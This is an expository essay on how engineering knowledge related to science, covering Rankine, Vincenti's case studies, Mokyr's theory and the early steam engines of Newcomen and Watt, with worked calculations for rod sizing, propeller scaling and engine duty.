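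Rankine set out the new subject in four large manuals, published between 1858 and 1869. In *Rankine, (William John) Macquorn*, Marsden (2004) writes that Rankine stated a general problem, solved it, and only then turned to the special cases that engineers met in practice. Where he knew of no principle, he collected the available data and hoped somebody would find one later. Readers complained that the books were long and difficult, but the manual on civil engineering had reached its twenty-fourth edition by 1914.

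### Sizing an iron rod

A simple design rule shows what Rankine meant by applying principles to practice. Suppose an engineer needs a round wrought-iron rod to hold up a steady load of 30,000 pounds. Good bar iron of the period broke at roughly 60,000 pounds per square inch of cross-section, so a rod with an area of half a square inch, about 0.8 inches across, would be on the point of breaking.

The engineer divides the breaking stress by a factor of safety to leave a margin. With a factor of four, the iron may carry 60,000 ÷ 4 = 15,000 pounds per square inch. The rod then needs an area of 30,000 ÷ 15,000 = 2 square inches, so its diameter must be √(4 × 2 ÷ π), or about 1.6 inches. A more cautious factor of six would require an area of 3 square inches and a diameter of nearly 2 inches.

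This calculation uses the area because, according to mechanics, the pull is spread over the whole cross-section. Engineers found the breaking stress by pulling sample bars apart in a testing machine, since nobody in 1858 could calculate it from the structure of iron. The factor of safety is a judgement, based on experience, of how much to allow for bad iron, careless workmanship, rust and loads heavier than planned.

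Theory can replace part of that judgement. Suppose the engineer attaches the load to the unstretched rod and releases it suddenly. The load gathers speed as the rod stretches, so it falls past the point where it would rest if lowered gently. If W is the weight of the load and x is the distance it has fallen at its lowest point, gravity has done W × x of work. The pull in the rod has grown steadily from zero to a maximum F, so the rod has stored ½ × F × x of energy. These two amounts must be equal, so F = 2W. A suddenly applied load therefore strains the rod twice as much as a steady one, and a rod with a safety factor of four under a steady load has a factor of only two when the same load is applied suddenly.

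Bunge would presumably have called this applied physics, and most of it is. But the factor of four does not follow from any law of physics, and the engineer cannot choose the size of the rod without it. Parkinson (2008) writes in *William John Macquorn Rankine* that Rankine insisted that applying science to engineering was a subject in its own right. The rod example gives his view fair but limited support.

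### Rankine's standing in his own time

Rankine's contemporaries were less sure of his standing than the simplest account suggests, in which he was a great physicist and engineer whose authority in both fields allowed him to unite them. Marsden (2013), in *Ranking Rankine*, finds that both scientists and engineers repeatedly judged him to be a "marginal" figure. If anything, engineers thought more highly of his science than scientists did, though they did not always value it.

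Rankine met setbacks among both engineers and physicists. The Institution of Civil Engineers in London never made him a full member, and he resigned as an associate in 1857. When he applied for a new engineering chair at Edinburgh in 1868, he lost to Fleeming Jenkin, apparently because the industrialist funding it wanted a professor who would take students into workshops. The physicist William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, joked that the most important thing about Rankine's theory of "molecular vortices" was its name.

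One of Rankine's own machines also failed. He and the shipbuilder James Robert Napier spent several years on a hot-air engine because Rankine had concluded from theory that it could be more efficient than any condensing steam engine. They eventually gave up their patent because they could not solve the practical problems.

The word "marginal" can be misleading, however. Rankine was a fellow of the Royal Society and the first president of the Institution of Engineers in Scotland, and Marsden reports that news of his death brought Glasgow to a standstill.

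Marsden's evidence suggests that engineering science did not win acceptance on merit alone. Meade argues that Rankine's manuals became standard works more through his campaign for the subject and his contacts than through their quality. Universities also differed on what counted as academic engineering. Marsden's thesis on Rankine, *Engineering science in Glasgow* (1992), describes how Robert Willis at Cambridge taught the geometry of moving machinery and left out forces, while Jenkin at Edinburgh built his course around economy.

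How engineering became a university subject is a separate question from whether its knowledge was sound or distinctive. The calculation for the rod would be just as good if nobody had offered Rankine a professorship. Smeaton's work on water wheels shows that engineers were producing this kind of knowledge a century before Rankine.

### Layton's mirror-image twins

The historian Edwin Layton suggested why someone like Rankine might fit badly among both scientists and engineers. In a 1971 article on nineteenth-century America, he called the two communities "mirror-image twins". By 1900, he argued, American engineers had copied the institutions of science, with their own societies, journals, university courses and research. But physicists gave the most credit to abstract theorists and less to people who built apparatus, while engineers most admired the designer of a successful machine and thought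 less of someone who only theorised.

Rankine's work on ships is a good example of the difference, although he was not American. In 1857 Napier gave him confidential data on the power, size, shape and speed of steamships, from which Rankine worked out a general formula for a ship's resistance. A physicist would have published it at once to get the credit, but Rankine could announce it only as an anagram, in a scientific journal in 1858, because the formula was commercially valuable.

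Layton also thought the two groups wanted different things from a theory. An engineer calculating the strength of a beam can treat it as a bundle of fibres, stretched on one side and squeezed on the other. This gives a usable answer. A physicist would most like to know what holds the material together, but the engineer's calculation does not need to explain that.

On this view, new knowledge can start with either scientists or engineers, and the other group usually has to rework it before using it. Layton's account is better as an explanation of how people behaved than as proof that there are two kinds of knowledge. Physicians and biologists, like engineers and scientists, admire different achievements, but they rely on the same facts about the body.

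### What engineers know

In his 1990 book, *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, Walter Vincenti tried to describe engineering knowledge itself. He used case studies from aviation to identify six categories of knowledge that designers use. Vincenti had spent seventeen years as a researcher at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the US government's aviation research agency, before moving to Stanford and later taking up history.

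| Category | Example from aircraft |
|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts | A fixed wing gives the lift, and an engine separately overcomes the drag |
| Criteria and specifications | How hard a pilot should have to pull on the stick in a turn |
| Theoretical tools | A formula for the lift of a wing |
| Quantitative data | The strength of an alloy; tables of propeller performance |
| Practical considerations | How much room a worker needs to put in a rivet |
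| Ways of going about design | Dividing a large problem into parts that can be solved separately |

Scientists supply some of the theoretical tools and some of the data, but little in the other rows. One example is how hard a pilot has to pull on the stick. Around the end of the First World War, pilots could say that an aeroplane handled well or badly, but designers could not turn that feeling into a specification. Over about twenty-five years, test pilots and engineers worked out which measurable quantities pilots were reacting to and what values they liked. The results are systematic and numerical, but nobody could have derived them from the physics of air, because they depend on what pilots find comfortable.

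Vincenti discussed another case in *What Engineers Know*, a late-1990s interview in Invention & Technology. In the 1840s Robert Stephenson had to carry a railway across the Menai Strait in Wales. British engineers thought suspension bridges too flexible for trains, and an arch would have blocked the masts of naval ships. Stephenson decided to run the trains through two iron box beams with unsupported spans of 450 feet.

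Nobody had built anything like Stephenson's tubular Britannia Bridge. His colleagues William Fairbairn and Eaton Hodgkinson tested model tubes, strengthened whichever part failed, and tested again. They found that the main danger was buckling in the thin top plates, which the load compressed. The mathematician Leonhard Euler had worked out how a slender column buckles a century earlier, but a comparable theory for flat plates came only around 1890, some forty years after the bridge opened.

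The design used too much iron and was badly ventilated, and engineers built only a few more bridges like it. But they later applied what Fairbairn and Hodgkinson had learned about thin plates to cranes, ships' hulls and eventually aircraft. Vincenti took this as evidence that engineers had produced a general body of knowledge that could be separated from the device that first required it.

Vincenti described engineers' method with a phrase from the psychologist Donald Campbell, "blind variation and selective retention". Engineers use judgement to choose what to try, but the variation is blind in the sense that they cannot foresee the result when a problem is really new. Vincenti also thought that practice normally comes before theory, and that one has to "look hard" for cases in which engineers had a well-developed theory first. Radio is one such case, and his own specialty, aviation, may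 contain others.

### Testing without a full theory

One of Vincenti's case studies was about parameter variation, in which engineers test a device or model repeatedly while changing one feature at a time. John Smeaton used the method in the 1750s to settle an argument among experts about whether undershot or overshot water wheels made better use of the water. In an undershot wheel, the stream pushes against blades at the bottom. In an overshot wheel, water pours into buckets at the top and its weight turns the wheel.

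The French mathematician Antoine Parent had already produced a theory of the undershot wheel in 1704. He assumed that the force on a blade is proportional to the square of the difference between the water's speed and the blade's speed. On this assumption, a wheel whose blades move at a fraction f of the water's speed captures f × (1 − f)² of the stream's power. This share is greatest when f is one-third, where it equals 4/27, or about 15 per cent.

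Smeaton built a model wheel about two feet across. A hand pump kept the water supply at a constant height, and the wheel wound up a cord that lifted a weight. He could calculate the input power from the amount of water and how far it fell, and the useful work from the weight and how far it rose. He changed the load until he found the weight that gave the best result, then altered the height of the water or the size of the opening and started again.

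The undershot wheel captured about a third of the water's power, more than twice the maximum in Parent's earlier theory, and it worked best at a higher speed than the theory gave. The overshot wheel was about twice as efficient as the undershot. Smeaton could tell mill owners which wheel to build and roughly how fast to run it, although he could not explain all his results. His measurements corrected Parent's theory, and a better theory followed in 1767, when Jean-Charles de Borda assumed that the wheel acts on the whole stream and not on a single blade's share of it. Borda's reasoning gives a maximum of half the water's power, reached when the wheel moves at half the water's speed.

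Most of Smeaton's results were ratios, such as the share of the power a wheel captured, so he could apply them to wheels of other sizes. He knew this was risky because friction, for instance, may take a larger share of the work in a small machine than in a large one. He therefore measured the model's friction and allowed for it. He also waited until 1759 to publish so that he could try his conclusions on real mills first. The same paper dealt with windmills and is the source of Smeaton's coefficient, which early aircraft designers used to calculate air pressure.

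William Durand and Everett Lesley used the method on a much larger scale at Stanford between 1916 and 1926, to provide data for designers of aircraft propellers. A partial theory treated each short piece of the blade as a small wing, much as the Wrights had done. But a propeller disturbs the air its own blades move through, and designers could not yet calculate this disturbance accurately enough.

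For their first series, Durand and Lesley made 48 model propellers, each three feet across, covering every combination of five features. They chose three values for the average pitch, the distance a propeller would move forward in one turn if it were a screw cutting through wood. They chose two values for each of the other four features: the width of the blade, its outline, its cross-section, and the way the pitch changed along it. They ran the propellers in a wind tunnel and measured thrust and power.

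To use the results on a full-sized propeller, an engineer needs only some simple physics. The speed of the blades through the air grows with the number of turns per second, n, multiplied by the diameter, D. Air pressure grows with the density of the air, ρ, and the square of that speed, while the area of the blades grows with D². This gives:

thrust = C × ρ × n² × D⁴

The number C has to come from experiment. It depends on the shape of the propeller and on V/(nD), where V is the speed of the aircraft. This ratio is the distance the propeller moves forward in each turn, measured in diameters. If a model and a full-sized propeller have the same shape and the same V/(nD), the air meets their blades at the same angles, and C should be the same for both.

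Suppose a designer wants a nine-foot propeller to turn 25 times a second on an aircraft flying at 120 miles per hour. The wind tunnel runs at 50 miles per hour, and the model is three feet across. To match V/(nD), the model must turn 25 × (50 ÷ 120) × (9 ÷ 3) = 31.25 times a second. If air density is the same, the thrust of the large propeller will be (25 ÷ 31.25)² × 3⁴, or about 52, times that of the model. If the model produces 10 pounds of thrust, the large propeller should produce about 520 pounds in flight. Power grows with n³ × D⁵, so the large propeller will need about 124 times as much power as the model.

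This calculation does not account for air friction, which affects a small, slow propeller differently from a large, fast one, or for the speed of sound, which the tips of a full-sized propeller may approach when those of the model do not. In 1924 Durand and Lesley checked their predictions by comparing five full-sized propellers in flight with models of the same shapes. The efficiencies agreed closely, but the thrust and power in flight were 6 to 10 per cent higher than predicted from the models, an error designers could tolerate and correct for.

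Durand and Lesley had only a partial theory of propellers. They could predict the performance of a propeller of any reasonable size if someone had already tested its shape, but they had to make another model to find the effect of a new shape. Vincenti concluded that engineers use parameter variation to get around the lack of an adequate theory when they cannot wait for one.

The method becomes expensive when many features matter. Testing every combination of five values for each of Durand and Lesley's five features would have required 3,125 propellers, so an engineer needs some idea of what is worth varying. No number of propeller tests would have led to the jet engine, either. Engineers need a more general theory to tell whether a whole type of machine is approaching its limits, and Edward Constant's idea of presumptive anomaly describes how theory can reveal such limits.

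### Mokyr's two kinds of knowledge

Vincenti explained how engineers learn what they need for a design. Joel Mokyr asked why such learning continued after the Industrial Revolution, when earlier bursts of invention had died out. He received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for his answer, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained in *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), edited by Kerstin Enflo and John Hassler.

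Mokyr divides useful knowledge into propositional knowledge, which describes regularities in nature and helps to explain why something works, and prescriptive knowledge, the instructions, drawings or recipes for making it work. He argues that before the Industrial Revolution, inventors had plenty of recipes but seldom knew why they worked. They could not easily tell which changes were promising, and they wasted effort on projects such as perpetual motion machines, which a better understanding would have ruled out. Windmills and the printing press were important inventions, but incomes in England and Sweden hardly grew between 1300 and 1700.

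According to Mokyr, growth became continuous once the two kinds of knowledge began to feed each other. Natural philosophers tried to explain a new machine, their explanation led to improvements, and the improved machine led to further questions. He also thought this required skilled artisans who could build what others had designed, and a society that did not let established interests block new methods.

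Steelmaking shows how a recipe can fail when nobody understands it. In 1856 Henry Bessemer announced that he could turn molten pig iron into steel by blowing air through it, which burns off the carbon. The companies that bought licences got brittle, useless metal. Bessemer had happened to use iron with very little phosphorus, and theirs contained more. Chemists identified the cause, but it took until the late 1870s for Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and his cousin Percy Gilchrist to find that they could remove the phosphorus by lining the furnace with a material that would combine with it. Until then, steelmakers could not use the process on much of Europe's iron ore.

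In *Knowledge, Enlightenment, and the Industrial Revolution* (2007), Mokyr defended his view against historians who gave artisans more of the credit. He accepts that artisans could make small improvements that added up to a lot, and that many early inventions, especially in textiles, came from dexterity, intuition and experience. But he thinks that a society with only artisans' knowledge will eventually stop improving. Southern and Eastern Asia had highly skilled artisans and long periods of little technical change. France also had many skilled artisans, yet for decades it could not match British steam engines. If skilled artisans had been enough, he argues, the Industrial Revolution could have happened centuries earlier.

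In *Review Essay*, a review of Mokyr's book *The Enlightened Economy*, the economic historian Gregory Clark (2012) doubts Mokyr's account and argues that craftsmen with little formal education made most of the Industrial Revolution by solving basic technical problems. He estimates that textiles accounted for at least half of England's productivity growth in the period, and finds that the leading textile inventors had little or no connection with the Enlightenment, the intellectual movement Mokyr credits. Italy's economy stagnated even though the country had Enlightenment scientists such as Alessandro Volta.

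Clark's deeper objection is that nobody could test the theory. Mokyr points out that the number of books on science, technology and medicine published in Britain rose by 285 per cent during the eighteenth century. Clark replies that the number of literary works rose by 255 per cent, and asks whether the novel caused the Industrial Revolution. The journalist David Walker welcomes Mokyr's prize but makes a similar complaint in *Joel Mokyr’s Nobel shows a path towards economics’ holy grail* (2025). He considers the ideas of the previous year's winners more popular than proven, and describes Mokyr's as "even less testable".

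Clark's evidence about textiles weakens Mokyr's argument less than it may appear to, because Mokyr had already accepted that the early textile machines owed little to science, and his main claim is about why improvement continued. But Clark is right that the argument is hard to test. Mokyr predicts that invention without understanding will stall but doesn't say how soon, so even fifty years of steady improvement would not refute him.

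It is also unclear how much understanding Mokyr's theory requires. The Nobel organisation's short summary, *Joel Mokyr* (2025), states that continued innovation needs scientific explanations of why things work. Mokyr's own category, propositional knowledge, is broader and includes artisans' knowledge. Smeaton's tables may or may not show enough understanding, because they describe regularities in how water drives a wheel but do not explain them.

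Mokyr's claim is almost bound to be true if measured regularities are enough, because engineers can hardly improve a machine for long without noticing what makes it work better. If he means explanations, the claim is much stronger and easier to test, and the improvements Smeaton made to Newcomen's engine through testing count against it.

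## Did the first steam engines need science?

Newcomen's engine worked because air presses on everything it touches. Experimenters first showed this about twenty years before he was born, so he could have learned it from their work. Historians disagree about whether he did, and about whether anyone could have built the engine without knowing it.

### From the barometer to Papin's cylinder

The research began with a practical problem. Suction pumps could not raise water more than about ten metres, and nobody knew why. Philosophers had explained suction by saying that nature abhors a vacuum, and argued from first principles about whether empty space could exist. According to Cohen, Galileo believed that experiments should settle the matter.

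In Florence in the early 1640s, Galileo's follower Evangelista Torricelli tried mercury instead of water. When he stood a full tube upside down in a dish of mercury, the column sank to a height of about 76 centimetres and left an apparently empty space above it. Torricelli concluded that air pressing on the mercury in the dish held the column up. Mercury is 13.6 times as dense as water, so the same air should support 0.76 × 13.6 = 10.3 metres of water, which is roughly the height at which the pumps failed.

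Other experimenters soon confirmed this. In 1648 Blaise Pascal had his brother-in-law carry a mercury tube up a mountain in central France, where there was less air overhead, and the column stood about eight centimetres lower at the summit. When Robert Boyle put a similar tube inside a glass vessel and pumped out the air, the mercury fell almost to the level of the dish.

Otto von Guericke, who invented the air pump, pumped the air out from under a piston, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down hard enough to raise more than 2,600 pounds. But somebody had to work the pump, which took at least as much effort as the piston gave back. To get useful work from the air, an inventor needed a way to empty the cylinder with less effort.

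Christiaan Huygens tried exploding gunpowder in a cylinder to drive the air out through valves, but this never emptied it completely. His former assistant Denis Papin replaced the gunpowder with water. In the design Papin published in 1690, a fire boiled a little water at the bottom of the cylinder, and the steam raised the piston. When the operator took the fire away, the steam turned back into water, which takes up less than a thousandth of the space, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down. Papin never turned this into a practical engine. His cylinder also served as the boiler, so it had to heat up and cool down for every stroke.

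### Savery's pump

Thomas Savery's pump of 1698 raised water without a piston. The operator filled a closed vessel with steam, then poured cold water over the outside to condense it. Atmospheric pressure pushed water up a pipe into the vessel. The operator then let in high-pressure steam, which forced the water out through a second pipe to a greater height.

The first half of this cycle could not raise water more than 10.3 metres, and Gardner, in *Raising water by fire*, puts the practical limit at about eight. Steam had to push the water the rest of the way, and every further ten metres required roughly another atmosphere of pressure. In a mine 150 feet (46 metres) deep, the steam would have had to push the water up the last 38 metres, at nearly four atmospheres above the outside air pressure. Ferguson explains that the metalworkers of the time could not make vessels that reliably held steam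 at such pressures. Savery suggested placing several engines one above another in the shaft, but this was impractical.

Savery's pump did work for smaller lifts. Owners used it to supply buildings and fountains with water and, from about 1750, to raise water that drove a water wheel.

### The force on Newcomen's piston

Newcomen avoided high-pressure steam by using air pressure to push a large piston. The pump was separate, so the ten-metre limit on suction no longer mattered. A jet of cold water condensed the steam, reducing the pressure under the piston to about half an atmosphere. The air above then pushed the piston down about six feet, and a chain pulled the beam down with it. An automatic valve gear stopped the spray and let in fresh steam, which blew out any air through a small "snifting" valve.

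The snifting valve was essential because cold water contains dissolved air. Without the valve, this air would have collected in the cylinder and stopped the engine after a number of strokes.

The greatest possible force on the piston is its area multiplied by the pressure of the air, about 14.7 pounds per square inch. The first engine's cylinder was 21 inches across, so its radius was 10.5 inches:

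area = π × 10.5² ≈ 346 square inches

greatest force = 346 × 14.7 ≈ 5,090 pounds

Ferguson reports that the piston lifted about one and a quarter tons, or 2,500 pounds, roughly half the maximum. It lifted no more mainly because the vacuum was only partial. Warm water gives off vapour, and at 80 °C the vapour presses with nearly half the force of the atmosphere. The operator could improve the vacuum by spraying in more cold water, but this cooled the cylinder, so the next stroke used more steam. James Watt later solved this problem.

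Lifting 2,500 pounds six feet, 14 times a minute, takes 210,000 foot-pounds of work a minute, or a little over six horsepower. The University of Houston gives a similar figure, five and a half horsepower, for an engine raising about 130 gallons a minute from 150 feet down. Guericke's piston had lifted about the same weight half a century earlier, but Newcomen's engine did so every few seconds, using only coal and water.

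### Cohen's argument

Cohen thinks nobody could have built this engine without the new science. He grants that, from the outside, its construction seems within the abilities of skilled craftsmen of other times and places. In the eleventh century, for instance, the Chinese official Su Sung built an enormous and intricate water clock. In Cohen's view, such craftsmen lacked the idea of creating an empty space so that the atmosphere would do work. Nobody feels the weight of the air, so people wouldn't learn of it through common sense.

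Cohen accepts that craftsmen can use a principle they know nothing about. Medieval organ builders skilfully used harmonics long before anyone identified them. But an organ builder can change a pipe and hear whether it sounds better. Cohen cannot imagine anyone using trial and error to arrive at a boiler, a cylinder, a piston and a way of condensing steam repeatedly. He argues that people who think it possible should have to show how.

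Cohen's comparison with the organ is persuasive, because a maker gets very little encouragement from a half-built engine. But he admits that the difficulty may only reflect the limits of his own imagination. Historians have often been unable to imagine how people without schooling did what they did.

Cohen accepts that science was not enough by itself. He surveyed about a dozen crafts that seventeenth-century scholars tried to improve with mathematics, including shipboard navigation, gunnery and river control. He found none in which the craftsmen felt obliged to change their methods, because the scholars had left out too much of what happens in the real world. Papin's cylinder would have had as little effect on practice if Newcomen, or someone like him, had not made the idea work.

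### What Newcomen knew

Ferguson also calls the work on air pressure "an indispensable prerequisite" of the engine, and thinks we should assume that Newcomen knew what Papin had published. This is reasonable, but nobody has proved that Newcomen read or heard about Papin's 1690 article, which was in Latin, in a Leipzig journal. Historians have found that some of Newcomen's fellow Baptists in Dartmouth had connections with people who knew Boyle and his former assistant Robert Hooke. News of Papin's work could have reached Newcomen that way, but there is no evidence that it did.

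The best-known story about Newcomen's sources is probably untrue. In 1797 the Scottish scientist John Robison claimed, citing papers at the Royal Society, that Hooke had advised Newcomen about Papin's work. Gardner reports that later researchers searched the same papers and could not confirm this. Crawford repeats the story as fact and dates Hooke's advice to 1703, the year Hooke died.

Two of Newcomen's contemporaries thought he knew very little science. The Swedish engineer Marten Triewald credited the engine to God, working through "ignorant folk" without university certificates. John Theophilus Desaguliers, a popular lecturer on science, wrote that "almost every Improvement has been owing to Chance", and thought Newcomen and his partner John Calley knew too little mathematics to calculate the engine's power. Ferguson considers both men vain and opinionated. Desaguliers also published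 an absurd tale about a boy who invented the automatic valves so that he could go fishing.

According to Triewald, Newcomen at first cooled the cylinder from outside, with a jacket of cold water. One day some of the water leaked in and condensed the steam so suddenly that the piston broke its chain and smashed the bottom of the cylinder. After this, Newcomen sprayed the water directly inside, which raised the engine's speed from three or four strokes a minute to twelve or more. If the story is true, he discovered the faster method by chance, but he already had the idea of condensing steam under a piston, since he had built the water jacket for that purpose.

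The parts that made Newcomen's engine practical came mostly from craft. The boiler resembled a brewer's copper. Ferguson traces the curved ends of the beam, which kept the chains vertical, to a picture in an English book on machines published in 1696. The valve gear may have been partly inspired by the moving figures on medieval clocks. Newcomen, an ironmonger who sold to mines and employed metalworkers, was better placed than Papin to combine these parts.

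Parts such as the water spray and the snifting valve are good evidence that scientists could not have built the engine without a craftsman. They do not show as clearly that the craftsman could have managed without the scientists, because they are useful only to someone who already wants to make a vacuum in a cylinder.

### A steam fountain built on the wrong theory

A machine by the French engineer Salomon de Caus is a more serious problem for Cohen. In 1615, almost thirty years before Torricelli's experiment, de Caus published a design for a solar-powered fountain. Copper vessels, partly full of water, stood above a cistern. During the day the sun heated the air and water inside, and the pressure forced water out through the fountain. At night the vessels cooled and drew up more water from the cistern through a one-way valve.

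De Caus used heat, cooling and atmospheric pressure to raise water, as Savery did eighty years later. But de Caus did not know that air has weight, and thought the vessels drew in water "in order to avoid emptiness". He gave a recipe for a heat-resistant cement to hold burning-glasses in the vessels, so he probably built at least a model.

Inventors had used steam for much longer, though usually for its pressure. In the first century Hero of Alexandria described devices driven by expanding hot air and steam. In the early seventeenth century the Spanish engineer Jerónimo de Ayanz tried to force water out of mines with steam. In the second half of de Caus's cycle, by contrast, the atmosphere lifts the water.

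The fountain was far from being an engine. If a vessel of damp air at 60 °C and atmospheric pressure cools to 20 °C, the pressure inside falls by only about a quarter, enough to raise water nine feet at most. The fountain also completed only one cycle a day. A vessel of pure steam would lose nearly all its pressure on cooling, and much faster.

Even so, de Caus showed that an inventor with the wrong theory could make the atmosphere do work. Ferguson thinks that Savery's circle probably knew of de Caus's devices, so someone might have arrived at Savery's pump without Torricelli or Boyle. Getting from there to Newcomen's engine would have been harder. An inventor who believed that nature abhors a vacuum might expect a piston to move into an emptied cylinder, but he could not infer from that belief how hard the piston would pull, or that doubling its area would double the force. He could have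 learned this by trying pistons of different sizes, if he had thought the effect worth pursuing. Guericke's demonstrations would have given him a good reason to think so.

### Watt and the heat that disappeared

In 1763 the University of Glasgow asked James Watt, its instrument maker, to repair a model of Newcomen's engine. He found that it used several times as much steam on each stroke as its cylinder could hold. The cold water sprayed into the cylinder chilled the metal every time, so much of the next steam condensed on the walls before it could fill the cylinder. The model was about a fifth of full size, so it had about five times as much wall for each cubic inch of steam, which made the waste easier to notice.

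The loss was large in full-sized engines too. The first engine's cylinder held about half a pound of steam. If each spray cooled 100 pounds of brass by 50 °F, warming the brass again would take roughly as much heat as warming 450 pounds of water by one degree, since brass needs about a tenth as much heat as the same weight of water. A pound of steam releases enough heat as it condenses to warm 970 pounds of water by one degree. The engine would therefore use nearly half a pound of extra steam (450 ÷ 970) on each stroke, almost doubling its consumption.

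Watt also measured how much heat the steam carried. In a passage Crawford quotes, Watt found to his surprise that steam could heat about six times its own weight of well water to boiling point. If the well water was at about 52 °F, each pound of steam had supplied 6 × (212 − 52) = 960 units of heat, close to the modern figure of 970. Watt asked his friend Joseph Black, the university's professor of chemistry, for an explanation. Black had already discovered that boiling water absorbs a great deal of heat without getting hotter, and that steam releases this "latent" heat when it condenses.

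Watt wanted to keep the cylinder as hot as the steam to avoid waste, but he needed to cool the steam below about 100 °F to get a good vacuum. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate cold vessel from which a pump had removed the air. When the piston reached the end of its stroke, a valve would open and the steam would rush into the vessel and condense, so the cylinder could stay hot. Ferguson writes that Watt's engine was twice as efficient as the best of Newcomen's type.

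Crawford thinks Black's theory led directly to the separate condenser. Robison had given Black similar credit in the eighteenth century. The Victorian biographer Samuel Smiles, in an account reproduced by Grace's Guide, thought conversations with Black had probably prompted Watt's experiments.

Watt wrote in a letter of 1814, *History of the origin of Mr Watt's improvements on the steam-engine*, that the theory of latent heat "did not lead to the improvements I afterwards made in the engine", though latent heat had helped him calculate how much cold water an engine needed. He complained that almost every later writer on latent heat had repeated Robison's mistake of thinking the theory had led to them. He said he had relied on the long-established fact that cold bodies condense steam, and on the more recent discovery that water in a vacuum boils below 100 °F.

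Watt was writing almost fifty years later, and he had a reputation to protect. Black had testified in a patent case in 1796–7 that Watt was the "sole inventor", but Watt could still have used Black's theory. The physics is better evidence for Watt's account. The heat needed to warm the cylinder depends on the metal, so the more latent heat steam carries, the less of it must condense to supply that heat. Someone who had learned only that steam has a large latent heat would therefore have had no particular reason to build a separate condenser.

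Watt needed his own measurements to invent the condenser, and he used what chemists had learned about boiling in a vacuum, but he probably didn't need Black's theory. He also worked at a university where the study of heat was unusually advanced, and it is hard to say how much he picked up there without noticing.

### What the inventors needed

The order of events is fairly clear. De Caus's fountain came first, followed by the science of air pressure, then Newcomen's and Watt's engines, and finally thermodynamics.

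It is harder to say whether the inventors needed the science. They did not need Carnot's theory, which did not yet exist. I think Newcomen more likely than not drew on the work on air pressure, at least indirectly, because he was trying to do exactly what Papin had proposed and started only a few years later. It is unclear whether he could have built his engine without it. Ferguson points out that nobody else claimed to have invented the engine first, so historians cannot compare Newcomen with a second inventor who did not know about the vacuum experiments.

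Engineers improved the engine for decades without a theory of heat engines. Cohen estimates that Smeaton's tests raised its efficiency from about 0.5 to 1 per cent, before Watt's design doubled it again. But engineers sometimes used the theory of air pressure. Around 1800 Richard Trevithick asked the mathematician Davies Giddy how much power he would lose by letting high-pressure steam escape into the air instead of condensing it. Giddy answered at once that Trevithick would lose one atmosphere of pressure, whatever the pressure of the steam.

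Nobody has found a letter or notebook written by Newcomen before 1712 that could settle what he owed to the scientists. A description of Papin's cylinder, or a load calculated from a piston's area and the air pressure, would show that he had used their work. He probably managed without them, as de Caus did, if he explained the engine by the idea that nature abhors a vacuum.

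## What thermodynamics changed in engine building

Engineers made the best steam engines about ten times as efficient between the 1770s and the 1840s, before anyone had a correct theory of heat. They made the largest gains in Cornwall, where the copper and tin mines flooded easily and coal was expensive because it had to come by sea from Wales.

### The Cornish pumping engines

Engineers rated a pumping engine by its duty, the number of pounds of water it raised one foot for each bushel of coal. In 1811 a group of Cornish mine managers began publishing their engines' duty every month, with details of each engine's design and operation. Joel Lean, a respected colleague, collected the figures for the publication, which became known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*.

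In September 1814, for example, the engine at a mine called Millanear made 291,440 strokes of six feet, lifted 16,027 pounds each time and burned 1,492 bushels of coal:

duty = 291,440 × 6 × 16,027 ÷ 1,492 ≈ 18.8 million

A bushel of coal weighed 84 to 94 pounds and contained very roughly 1,000 million foot-pounds of energy. A duty of ten million foot-pounds per bushel therefore corresponds to an efficiency of about 1 per cent, and the Millanear engine turned just under 2 per cent of the energy in its coal into useful work.

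This was typical of the early reports, and no better than Watt's engines had done. *The Cornish Pumping Engine* (Pole, 1844) gives an average of 19.6 million for seventeen of Watt's engines in 1793. In a letter reproduced by Grace's Guide, Richard Trevithick wrote that his new high-pressure engine at Wheal Prosper, built in 1811 or 1812, was doing 40 million, nearly double any other engine in the county. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) quotes Pole's figures for 1821 to 1844, when the average rose from 28 million to over 50 million and the best engines went from 47 million to more than 100 million, or about 10 per cent efficiency.

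Much of the gain came from using steam expansively. In a simple engine, steam flows into the cylinder until the piston reaches the end of its stroke. In an expansive engine, a valve shuts off the steam early, and the steam already in the cylinder goes on pushing the piston with less and less force. Suppose the valve closes a quarter of the way along. If the pressure falls in proportion as the volume grows, which is Boyle's law for air and roughly true of steam, the work done, as a share of what a full cylinder of steam would do, is:

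¼ × (1 + ln 4) ≈ 0.60

The engine does 60 per cent of the work with 25 per cent of the steam, so each pound of steam does 2.4 times as much work.

Watt had tried expanding steam in the cylinder, but his steam was barely above atmospheric pressure. If steam at 15 pounds per square inch expands to four times its volume, its pressure falls below 4 pounds, hardly enough to overcome friction and the pressure of the vapour left in the condenser. Steam that starts at 60 pounds is still at about 15 after the same expansion. High pressure alone saved no coal. Trevithick's earlier engines, which released high-pressure steam without expanding it much, burned about a quarter more coal than Watt's. But making a pound of steam at 150 °C takes only about 3 per cent more heat than making a pound at 100 °C, and an engine can expand the hotter steam much further.

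Nuvolari writes in *Data for engineering design* that engineers of the time still thought steam drove an engine by its pressure, not its heat, and had no theoretical principles that could account for these savings. The second claim is slightly too strong, because Watt had estimated the gain from expansion in the 1780s with a calculation much like the one above. But no one could use Boyle's law to calculate the most work a bushel of coal could yield.

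In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer used the caloric theory, which treated heat as a substance, to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. Cornish engines had passed 80 million about ten years earlier, but Palmer concluded that the Cornish figures must be wrong because they were "surpassing the limits Nature has assigned steam to perform". The same year the East London Waterworks bought a second-hand Cornish engine on condition that it maintain a duty of 90 million for twelve months. Tests there gave 90.8 million, compared with 40 million for a Boulton and Watt engine.

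Nuvolari thinks the monthly reports caused the rapid improvement. Investors usually owned shares in several mines, so they benefited when any mine's engine improved. Engineers wanted everyone to see their good results because they were looking for their next commission. Trevithick did not patent his engine, and others copied it freely. The reports probably helped, but they began at almost the same time as Trevithick's engine, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from sharing information and how much from a better design.

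Progress was slower outside Cornwall. *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50* (Nuvolari and Verspagen, 2009) describes how Lancashire kept using Watt's low-pressure engine even though engineers were widely discussing the Cornish results. One reason was cheap coal, and another was that many engineers did not believe savings that nobody could explain.

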